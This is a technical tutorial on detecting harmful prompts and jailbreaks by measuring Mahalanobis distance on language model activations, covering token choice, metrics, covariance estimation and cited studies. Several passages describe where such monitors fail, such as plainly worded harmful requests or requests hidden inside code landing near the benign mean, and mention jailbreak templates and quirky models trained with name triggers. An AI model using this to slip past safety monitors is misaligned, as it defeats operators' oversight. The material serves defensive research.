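# Detecting harmful prompts with Mahalanobis distance on language model activations

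## What the Mahalanobis score measures

A Mahalanobis detector screens requests to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It scores each request by how far the model's internal state is from the states that known requests produce. Companies that run language models forbid some uses, such as help with building weapons or committing fraud, and train the models to refuse. This training fails often enough that many operators add a second check. One option is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A detector that uses the main model's internal state needs far less computation, because the main model already computes that state to answer the request. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Mahalanobis detector adds under 0.001% to the computation needed to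 process the prompt.

### From a prompt to a vector

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in this model), and every layer adds something to every vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

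$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t).$$

The attention term brings in information from token $t$ and the tokens before it. The MLP term is the output of a small neural network that processes each position separately. Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation.

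Detectors usually take the activation at the last token because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. For example, Zhao and colleagues use a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room. The activation at "kill" is the same whether the next words are "the lights" or "my neighbour".

Other ways to get one vector per prompt include mean pooling, which averages over the tokens, and max pooling, which takes the largest value over them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared last-token reading with max pooling for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the last token separated the labels better in all six cases. But in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which tested detectors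 for environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best on the environmental task and max pooling worked best on the other two. Max pooling might also do better on a long harmless document with one dangerous line in the middle.

Averaging a prompt's token activations and then computing the Mahalanobis distance can give a different result from averaging the per-token distances. Tokens on opposite sides of the centre can each be far from it while their average activation lies at the centre. With a linear score, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the per-token scores, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines its mean probe as such an average.

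A detector that reads the "last token" can use either the end of the user's text or the end of the chat template, which adds a few marker tokens after the user's final word. Zhao and colleagues tested what each position encodes in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At every layer, they computed one centre for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which centre the activations resembled more when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the user's text, accepted harmful instructions mostly resembled the refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, they resembled the accepted harmless ones.

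A detector that reads activations after the template may largely be measuring whether the model is about to refuse. This is a problem because the prompts an operator most needs to catch are the ones the model won't refuse. The evidence comes from averages over groups of prompts in three fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, so I would test the token position on the model at hand.

### Harmful prompts and jailbreaks

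A harmful prompt is a request for content or help that the operator's policy forbids. A jailbreak is a harmful prompt that someone has rewritten or combined with other text so that the model answers it. Zhao and colleagues use three kinds: odd-looking strings that an optimisation procedure appends to the request, rewordings that use persuasion techniques, and ready-made templates with a slot for the request.

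Harmful requests and jailbreaks need separate terms because the text a jailbreak wraps around a request also changes the activation. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) flagged 92–100% of one well-known family of jailbreak templates, which tell the model to ignore all its rules, but was weak on harmful requests without such framing. A high detection rate for jailbreaks can therefore mean that a detector is responding to the template rather than the harmful request.

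### Distance in units of spread

Suppose an engineer has the activations of some reference prompts, the known prompts that serve to fit the detector. The mean $\mu$ is their average, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table with one row and one column per coordinate. Its entry for coordinates $i$ and $j$ is the average of $(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$ over the reference prompts. On the diagonal stand the variances, which give the spread of each coordinate. Off the diagonal, a positive entry means that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $x$ from the mean is

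$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

The inverse matrix in the middle looks forbidding, but all it does is rescale. Define a new vector $y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. Its squared ordinary length is

$$y^\top y = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu) = d(x)^2,$$

and the covariance of the reference data in the new coordinates is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$, the identity matrix, which means variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In words: find the directions along which the data vary independently, divide by the standard deviation along each, and then measure with an ordinary ruler.

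Suppose benign prompts in two dimensions have mean $(0,0)$, variance 9 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second, and no correlation. The point $(6,0)$ is at ordinary distance 6 from the mean, and its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{36/9} = 2$. The point $(0,3)$ is at ordinary distance 3, and its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{9/1} = 3$. The point $(6,0)$ is farther from the mean by ordinary distance but has the smaller Mahalanobis distance, because benign prompts vary more along the first coordinate, where the standard deviation is 3 rather than 1.

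Correlation between coordinates also affects the Mahalanobis distance. If both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, the benign prompts form a narrow diagonal cloud. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but $(1,1)$ lies along the cloud, at Mahalanobis distance 1.05, and $(1,-1)$ lies across it, at 3.16.

If the benign prompts follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and covariance matrix, then the probability density at $x$ depends on $x$ only through $d(x)$. In the first example, which has two dimensions, about 13.5% of benign prompts would then lie farther than distance 2 from the mean, and about 1.1% farther than distance 3. These percentages change with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of the reference distribution equals the number of dimensions,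 so with 4,096 coordinates a typical benign prompt is about 64 units from the mean, and a distance of 3 would be extremely unusual.

The score shrinks shifts along directions in which reference prompts already vary a lot (plausibly topic, language and length) and magnifies shifts along directions in which they vary little. This rescaling helps detect harmful prompts if they differ from benign ones in a low-variance direction, but it hides them if they differ along a high-variance direction, as at $(6,0)$.

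### Where the measure comes from

Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, an Indian statistician, devised the measure for data on human bodies. *C R Rao and Mahalanobis’ distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020) traces it to a conversation at the Indian Science Congress of 1920, where Nelson Annandale asked for help with measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta. The original statistic compared two populations with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$, $D^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. The standard reference is *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936), although *Mahalanobis Distance* (McLachlan, 1999) dates the proposal to a 1930 paper. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) brought the measure into the study of neural networks as a general way to detect images unlike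 anything in a classifier's training set. Lee and colleagues took the classifier's internal features for the training images, computed one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, and scored each new image by its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, Lee and colleagues' method caught 90.9% of foreign images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method. Their full method adds a small perturbation to each input and combines scores from several layers. On another pair of datasets, the plain distance alone caught 54.5% of foreign images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN, and these additions raised its rate to 96.4%.

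The argument for expecting Gaussian features also carries over badly from image classifiers to prompts. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as the softmax, the final step of an image classifier. This suggests that trained features might be Gaussian but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can give the same formula. A language model has no final step that sorts prompts into harmful and benign, so whether its activations are close enough to Gaussian for the score to work is an empirical question.

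### Linear probes and the figures of merit

The usual competitor is a linear probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes in general as small classifiers trained on a model's frozen activations. A linear one computes $w^\top x + b$, where training on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Suppose that training on benign and harmful prompts in the two-dimensional example gave $w=(0,2)$ and $b=-4$, with positive scores meaning harmful:

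| Point | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 3 | −10 |

Logistic regression turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88 and a score of −4 into 0.02. The last two rows show how the methods differ. The probe scores points along one direction, so it classifies $(0,-3)$ as benign with high confidence. Mahalanobis distance is the same on opposite sides of the benign mean, so it gives $(0,-3)$ and $(0,3)$ the same score. This causes false alarms when harmful prompts always lie on one side, but it helps detect new kinds of attack that fall outside the regions covered by the labelled examples.

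Published work compares such detectors using several metrics. One is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the value doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. For example, if two harmful prompts score 70 and 66 and three benign ones score 68, 64 and 61, the harmful prompt has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

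Computing F1 requires a threshold. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and recall $R$ is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A detector that flags 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones has a precision of 80/90 and an F1 of 0.84 on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. On 100 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 80/180 and an F1 of 0.57. F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of harmful prompts are therefore not comparable, which matters here because Chrabąszcz and colleagues report their main results as F1.

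The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate comes closest to what an operator experiences. If the threshold is set to flag 10 of 1,000 benign prompts held out from the fit, and 60 of 100 harmful prompts score above it, the detection rate is 60% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. In the breakdown by Lee and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939 and ODIN had 0.967, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the Mahalanobis score caught 54.5% of out-of-distribution inputs, while ODIN caught 86.6%.

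A false-alarm rate also depends on which benign prompts are used to measure it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

### The order of decisions

To build a Mahalanobis detector, a developer picks a layer and a token position, collects reference prompts, and decides whether to fit benign prompts alone or add a mean for harmful ones. The developer then estimates a covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand prompts without regularization. The developer may also reduce the number of dimensions or combine several layers. After setting the threshold on held-out prompts, the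 developer trains a linear probe on the same activations to check whether the Gaussian detector performs better.

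## Fitting one Gaussian to benign prompts

The simplest Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the activations of benign prompts and flags a new prompt if its activation lies too far from them. The fit uses no harmful prompts, so this is a one-class method, a form of anomaly detection.

### The procedure

1. Collect benign prompts as the reference set, and keep a separate batch of benign prompts out of the fit.
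2. Run the model on each reference prompt and store the activation at the chosen layer and token position.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the stored activations.
4. Invert $\Sigma$, after shrinkage if the reference set is too small to give a stable inverse.
5. For each new prompt, take the activation $x$ at the same layer and position and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d(x)^2$.
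6. Flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the held-out batch.

The detector has to store only the mean and the inverse matrix. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, or about 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Scoring a prompt takes little more than one multiplication by this matrix.

The main argument for fitting only benign prompts is that it doesn't require a list of known harms. A classifier trained on labelled attacks may miss attacks unlike those in its training set. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) argues that this favours attackers, who need only one kind of prompt the classifier wasn't trained on, while defenders must keep adding examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) makes a similar case and adds that a labelled set can lack whole categories of harm. Benign prompts are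 also easy to collect, since most ordinary traffic is benign. However, unfiltered traffic will contain some harmful prompts, which stretch the Gaussian towards the region it should exclude.

Ganguly and colleagues also show that the covariance matrix helps. They compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the mean of the safe texts gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. Their vectors came from separate sentence-embedding models, so the figures don't carry over directly to the residual stream.

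They go further and claim that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to work. That is plausible for the odd-looking strings that optimisation produces, but a plainly worded harmful request can look ordinary.

### What the distance leaves out

The benign prompts contain no information about the direction in which harmful prompts differ from them. Suppose the second coordinate in the earlier two-dimensional example rose with talk of weapons and fell with talk of baking. A request for a bomb recipe at $(0,3)$ would then get the same score as an unusually technical question about bread at $(0,-3)$.

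Ignoring which side of the mean a prompt falls on reduces detection fairly little. Suppose harmful prompts have the same distribution as benign ones except for a shift of three standard deviations along one direction, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. A detector that measures only that direction and flags only the correct side catches 75% of harmful prompts. If it flags both sides, its threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations, and it catches 66%.

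Ignoring the direction costs far more. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each direction along which the benign prompts vary independently:

$$d(x)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Here $l_j$ is the offset of the new activation from the mean along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the benign prompts along it. For benign prompts, the sum over all 4,096 directions has a mean of 4,096 and, if the activations are Gaussian, a standard deviation of about 90. The shift of three standard deviations in one direction adds only 9 on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the full distance would therefore catch about 1.3% of these harmful prompts, barely better than flagging prompts at random.

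In the same calculation, the detector does much better if harmful prompts differ from benign ones in many directions at once. A shift of one standard deviation in each of 400 directions adds 400 to the squared distance, and the detector catches about 97% of harmful prompts. These percentages are only illustrations, because real activations aren't exactly Gaussian and their covariance isn't known exactly. But the calculation helps show why a one-class detector can do well on jailbreaks with strange formatting and badly on harmful requests that differ from benign ones mainly in purpose.

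The extra weight on directions in which benign prompts vary little can also cause false alarms. For example, if an unfamiliar but harmless file format moves the activation by 1 along a direction with variance 0.01, that shift adds 100 to the squared distance.

A prompt can also be unusual because it is too close to the mean. If benign activations follow a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of them lie at a Mahalanobis distance of 62 to 66 from the mean. Ganguly and colleagues found a similar thin shell when they measured the Euclidean distances of their 10,000 safe texts from the mean. A prompt at distance 40 would be as unlike the reference prompts as one at distance 90, but the usual rule misses it because it flags only large distances.

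### The reference prompts define "normal"

The detector flags whatever is rare in the reference set, harmful or not. Ganguly and colleagues built their reference set from about 40,000 prompts, drawn equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of everyday instructions. A hospital that used the same set could get many false alarms on questions about overdoses, which everyday instructions rarely mention. Adding toxicology questions would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make the detector less likely to flag some questions about poisoning someone.

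The same sensitivity can inflate test results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names ("Alice") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others ("Bob"). They fitted detectors to Alice prompts alone and tested whether the detectors flagged Bob prompts. An earlier version of the task used one name per group, and they suspected that detectors were partly responding to the name itself. They then gave each group 16 names and tested on names that weren't in the prompts used for fitting. On all but one task, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, an open model, did no better than before, and it often did much worse.

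The tests in *Trust the Typical* may have a similar problem. In each test, the harmful texts come from the benchmark's own dataset and the safe texts from the three instruction collections. The full method, which scores each text by its relation to its nearest neighbours, detects 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. But OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector that merely separated tweets from instructions would also do well. The reported 75% drop in wrong refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, is better evidence, because a detector of style alone would not obviously produce it.

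### Benign prompts in several clusters

Chat, code and mathematics prompts probably produce quite different activations, and a single Gaussian fitted to all of them also covers the gaps between them. Suppose there are equal numbers of chat and code prompts, with chat centred on $(-4,0)$, code centred on $(4,0)$, and variance 1 along each coordinate within each cluster. The Gaussian fitted to both clusters has mean $(0,0)$, variance 17 along the first coordinate and variance 1 along the second.

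| Point | Distance from the single Gaussian | Distance from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a typical code prompt | 0.97 | 0 |
| (0, 0), midway between the clusters | 0 | 4 |
| (4, 3), an unusual code prompt | 3.15 | 3 |

The Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the mean of the single Gaussian, even though almost no benign prompt produces an activation near it. A prompt that hides a request for advice inside code might have an activation close to this mean.

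One remedy is a Gaussian mixture, which gives each cluster $k$ its own mean $\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the prompts:

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

The alarm score is $-\log p(x)$. For a single Gaussian, this equals $d(x)^2/2$ plus a constant, the identity behind the detector of odd sentences in *How is BERT surprised?* (2021). A mixture with one component therefore ranks prompts exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. When the clusters lie far apart, one term dominates the sum for any given prompt, and the score is approximately

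$$-\log p(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}d_k(x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| - \log \pi_k + \text{constant},$$

where $d_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the dominant cluster. If all clusters have the same covariance and the same size, this ranks prompts by their distance to the nearest cluster, which is much simpler to compute. With a separate covariance for each cluster, the $\log|\Sigma_k|$ term matters. Without it, one loose cluster with large variances could be the nearest cluster for almost everything and let most prompts through.

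An operator can define the clusters by the source of the prompts or find them with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its activations. Chen and colleagues explain that too few clusters leave different kinds of prompt mixed together, while too many leave too few prompts in each cluster to estimate its covariance. For example, 10,000 prompts split into 50 equal clusters give 200 prompts per cluster. Those 200 points vary along at most 199 directions, so a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from them has no inverse. Pooling the deviations from all cluster means into one shared covariance avoids most of this problem, as Lee and colleagues did for the classes of their image classifier.

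Ganguly and colleagues chose the number of components from a list of values from 1 to 64, using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They could use many components because they fitted the mixture to 12 summary features per text, such as how densely safe texts surround it, instead of to the embeddings.

The detector of Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that clusters help detect harmful prompts. It passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and runs k-means on the benign prompts' features. A new prompt's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, computed only on the features that benign prompts activate most often. The detector's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.057 higher than a single Gaussian's on five of six models, and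 0.045 lower on the sixth, Gemma 4 26B. The two methods also differ in their features and distance measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clusters contributed.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the reference data. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the reference and tried to detect images from CIFAR-10, a similar set with other classes. The two sets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the largest variance but had similar distances along the rest. Mahalanobis distance adds up the contributions from every direction, so the similar ones obscured the difference.

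Their fix subtracts a background distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x) = d_k(x)^2 - d_0(x)^2.$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance to class $k$, using a covariance shared by all classes, and $d_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data. The alarm score is the smallest value of $d_k - d_0$ over the classes. Along a direction in which the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions to the difference nearly cancel. On the CIFAR task, the AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811.

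The gain from using the relative distance depends on the features. Ren and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model, on requests to a digital assistant that fell outside its supported topics. With the pretrained model, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the supported requests, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. In a later image benchmark, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance performed poorly on inputs close to the reference data.

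The cancellation can remove the signal from harmful prompts along with the noise. In the chat-and-code example, the clusters differ only along the first coordinate, so the second coordinate drops out of the relative score. The ordinary code prompt at $(4,0)$ and the unusual one at $(4,3)$ both score $-0.94$. If harmful prompts differ from benign ones along a direction in which chat and code don't differ, the relative distance detects them less well than the plain distance.

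If the operator has only one benign class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are identical, so every prompt scores zero. To use relative Mahalanobis distance, the operator has to split the benign prompts into clusters or fit the background Gaussian to a broader collection of text.

### The first use on harmful requests

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, section 5.4), from Anthropic, describes an early test on requests to a chat assistant. The researchers wanted to reject strange or harmful requests without training on examples of them. They fitted the mean and covariance only to activations from conversations in which people asked their models for help with ordinary tasks. They then tested whether prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies scored higher.

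Their reference data had no natural classes, so Bai and colleagues replaced the relative distance with a simplified version:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$ keeps the variances and sets all correlations to zero, so the score is high when the coordinates have an unusual combination of values, even if no single value is unusual. In the earlier example with correlation 0.8, the point $(1,1)$, which lies along the cloud, scores $1.11-2=-0.89$. The point $(1,-1)$, which lies across it, scores $10-2=8$. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the two terms are equal and the score is zero everywhere, including at $(0,3)$.

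The team tried models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and took activations from different layers. Larger models gave better detection, and in the large models the middle layers worked best. The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the largest model, which has 64 layers. This means a random helpful prompt scored higher than a random harmful one about one time in seven. The simplified score beat the plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size.

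Johnston and colleagues found the opposite on their quirky models. In preliminary experiments, the simplified score did worse than the plain distance, and they dropped it. They add that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got the same result on an earlier version of the task in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The detectors in these experiments had to flag when a model was using a faulty rule to answer questions about arithmetic, cities or the sentiment of a text, and none of the experiments involved harmful prompts.

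The methods differed too, as Mallen and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to the outputs of probes at each layer, which form a much shorter vector than an activation. They also describe the modified distance as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which doesn't match the formula above, though this may be loose wording. The conflicting results don't settle which score is better for harmful prompts, and an operator can compute both from the same fit.

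The quirky-model experiments are more informative about when such distances work. The plain distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely by task and layer. Some layers gave perfect detection on addition, while results on Llama were close to chance on several non-arithmetic tasks. More elaborate scores barely changed this pattern. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the plain distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a method that compares the density of reference points around a prompt with the density around its neighbours.

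EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a progress report from the research group behind these experiments, explains much of the variation by how far apart the two groups of prompts lie. The group measured the separation at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the two centres divided by the total variance of all the prompts. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral even though it had clearly learned the faulty behaviour on most tasks. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. The same measure could be useful for harmful prompts, but computing it requires some harmful prompts, which the one-class method is meant to avoid.

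### Adding a few harmful examples

Bai and colleagues also tested how much a few harmful examples would help. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations of all the helpful training prompts and $M$ harmful prompts, repeating the harmful ones until the two classes were the same size, and used its output instead of the distance as the alarm score. With $M = 10$, the AUROC for the 64-layer model was $0.94 \pm 0.02$, compared with about 0.85 for the best one-class result. A model with 4 layers and 13 million parameters reached $0.86 \pm 0.01$ with 10 examples, about as good as the one-class detector on a model 4,000 times larger.

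The improvement is consistent with the calculation with 4,096 directions. Ten harmful prompts give a rough estimate of the direction in which harmful prompts lie, so the classifier can ignore most other directions. However, the test favours the classifier because the 10 examples came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect a type of attack missing from that collection, which the one-class fit is meant to handle.

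## Estimating the covariance when dimensions outnumber prompts

The calculations so far took the covariance matrix as known. In practice an engineer has to estimate it from the reference prompts, usually with the sample covariance

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the activations of the $n$ reference prompts and $\bar x$ is their average. The Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of this matrix. With $D = 4{,}096$ coordinates and a few hundred prompts, $S$ has no inverse. With somewhat more prompts than coordinates it has one, but the inverse is too large by a predictable factor.

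### Fewer prompts than dimensions

A set of 200 reference prompts varies along at most 199 directions, because the deviations $x_i-\bar x$ add up to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others. The sample covariance $S$ therefore has rank at most 199. Along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,897, the sample variance is zero, and the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero.

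Numerical libraries offer a way around this, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $S^+$. It inverts the positive variances and gives every zero-variance direction a weight of zero. The code then runs, but the scores of the reference prompts carry no information. To see why, put the deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ with 4,096 rows and 200 columns, so that $S = XX^\top/(n-1)$. The squared distances of the reference prompts are the diagonal entries of

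$$X^\top S^{+} X = (n-1)\,X^\top (XX^\top)^{+} X = (n-1)\,P,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the space that the rows of $X$ span. Each row has 200 entries that add up to zero. If 199 of the deviations are independent, the rows span every vector of that kind, so $P$ is the identity matrix with $1/n$ subtracted from each entry. Its diagonal entries are all $1-1/n$, and every reference prompt gets the squared distance

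$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = \frac{199^2}{200} \approx 198.$$

Every prompt in the set, from the most ordinary to the strangest, scores 198, and would score the same if random numbers replaced the activations.

New prompts do get different scores, but on a different scale from the training prompts. If benign activations were Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, a new benign prompt would score about 10 on average, because most of its offset from the mean lies in directions that the pseudo-inverse ignores. A threshold near 198 would then almost never flag a prompt. A harmful prompt that differs from benign ones only along the ignored directions would also get the same score as a benign prompt.

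### Barely enough prompts

From 4,097 prompts on, $S$ normally has an inverse. Kubokawa and Inoue (2012), in *Estimation of Covariance and Precision Matrices in High Dimension*, warn that this inverse can be unstable when the dimension is large and close to the sample size. They also give the constant that removes its bias for Gaussian data. With $V=(n-1)S$, the unbiased estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is $(m-1)V^{-1}$, where $m$ is the number of degrees of freedom minus the dimension. Estimating the mean uses up one degree of freedom, so $m = n-1-D$, and therefore

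$$E[S^{-1}] = \frac{n-1}{n-D-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

With 8,192 prompts, the inverse of $S$ is too large by a factor of 8,191/4,094, or about 2, on average. This happens because underestimating a variance changes its inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true variance is 1 and two estimates are 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates average 1, but their inverses average 1.33. In high dimensions the errors are large. When every true variance is 1 and there are twice as many prompts as dimensions, the estimated variances along the principal directions of $S$ range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

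The reference prompts hide this error. Their squared distances add up to $(n-1)\,\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1}S) = (n-1)D$, so they average $(n-1)D/n$, or about 4,096, whatever the data. A new benign prompt had no part in the estimate. Its offset from $\bar x$ has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, and its expected squared distance is

$$\Bigl(1+\frac1n\Bigr)\,D\,\frac{n-1}{n-D-2}.$$

| Reference prompts | Inflation of the inverse | Mean squared distance of new benign prompts |
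|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.54 | 22,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.00 | 8,200 |
| 20,000 | 1.26 | 5,150 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 4,270 |

With 8,192 prompts, a threshold set on the reference prompts would flag practically every new benign prompt. Even with 100,000 prompts, the squared distances of new benign prompts average about two standard deviations above the theoretical mean of 4,096, so the threshold has to come from held-out prompts.

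Setting the threshold on held-out prompts corrects the false-alarm rate, but the detector still ranks prompts less accurately than it would with the true covariance. In the earlier example, harmful prompts differed from benign ones by one standard deviation in each of 400 directions, and the detector with the true covariance caught about 97% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a covariance estimated from 8,192 prompts, the shift adds 800 to the squared distance instead of 400, but the standard deviation of the benign scores grows from about 90 to about 256. By the same normal approximation, the detector catches about 77% at that false-alarm rate.

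### Shrinkage towards equal variances

The standard remedy mixes $S$ with a simpler matrix that has a stable inverse. Ridge regularisation adds the same constant to every variance:

$$\hat\Sigma = S + \lambda I.$$

The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage takes a weighted average of $S$ and a matrix with equal variances and no correlations:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-a)\,S + a\,\bar v\,I, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{D}.$$

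Here $\bar v$ is the average variance and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the shrinkage strength. Both formulas assume that, without further evidence, all directions are equally variable. If $\lambda = \bar v\,a/(1-a)$, the two matrices differ only by a constant factor, so they rank prompts identically. The two methods therefore differ only in how the strength is set.

As an example of what the strength does, suppose the sample variances along three axes are 100, 1 and 0, so that $\bar v = 33.67$. The last two columns show how much an offset of 2 along one axis adds to the squared distance.

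| Strength $a$ | Variances after shrinkage | Offset of 2 on the second axis | Offset of 2 on the third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 1, 0 | 4 | undefined |
| 0.01 | 99.3, 1.33, 0.34 | 3.02 | 11.9 |
| 0.1 | 93.4, 4.27, 3.37 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 33.7, 33.7, 33.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The reference prompts do not vary along the third axis, so the shrinkage strength $a$ alone determines how much a deviation along that axis contributes to the score. Reducing $a$ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases this contribution tenfold. At full shrinkage, all three axes have the same variance, so the detector ranks prompts by Euclidean distance to the mean.

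With 200 prompts, 3,897 directions behave like the third axis. The squared distance splits into two parts:

$$d(x)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{199}\frac{l_j^2}{(1-a)\lambda_j + a\bar v} \;+\; \frac{q^2}{a\,\bar v}.$$

The sum covers the directions in which the reference prompts vary, with sample variances $\lambda_j$ and offsets $l_j$. The length of the part of the offset outside the span of these directions is $q$. When $a$ is very small, the second term dominates and the score depends almost entirely on $q$. A large $q$ can indicate a prompt unlike anything in the reference set, but new benign prompts also have a large $q$ when the reference set is small.

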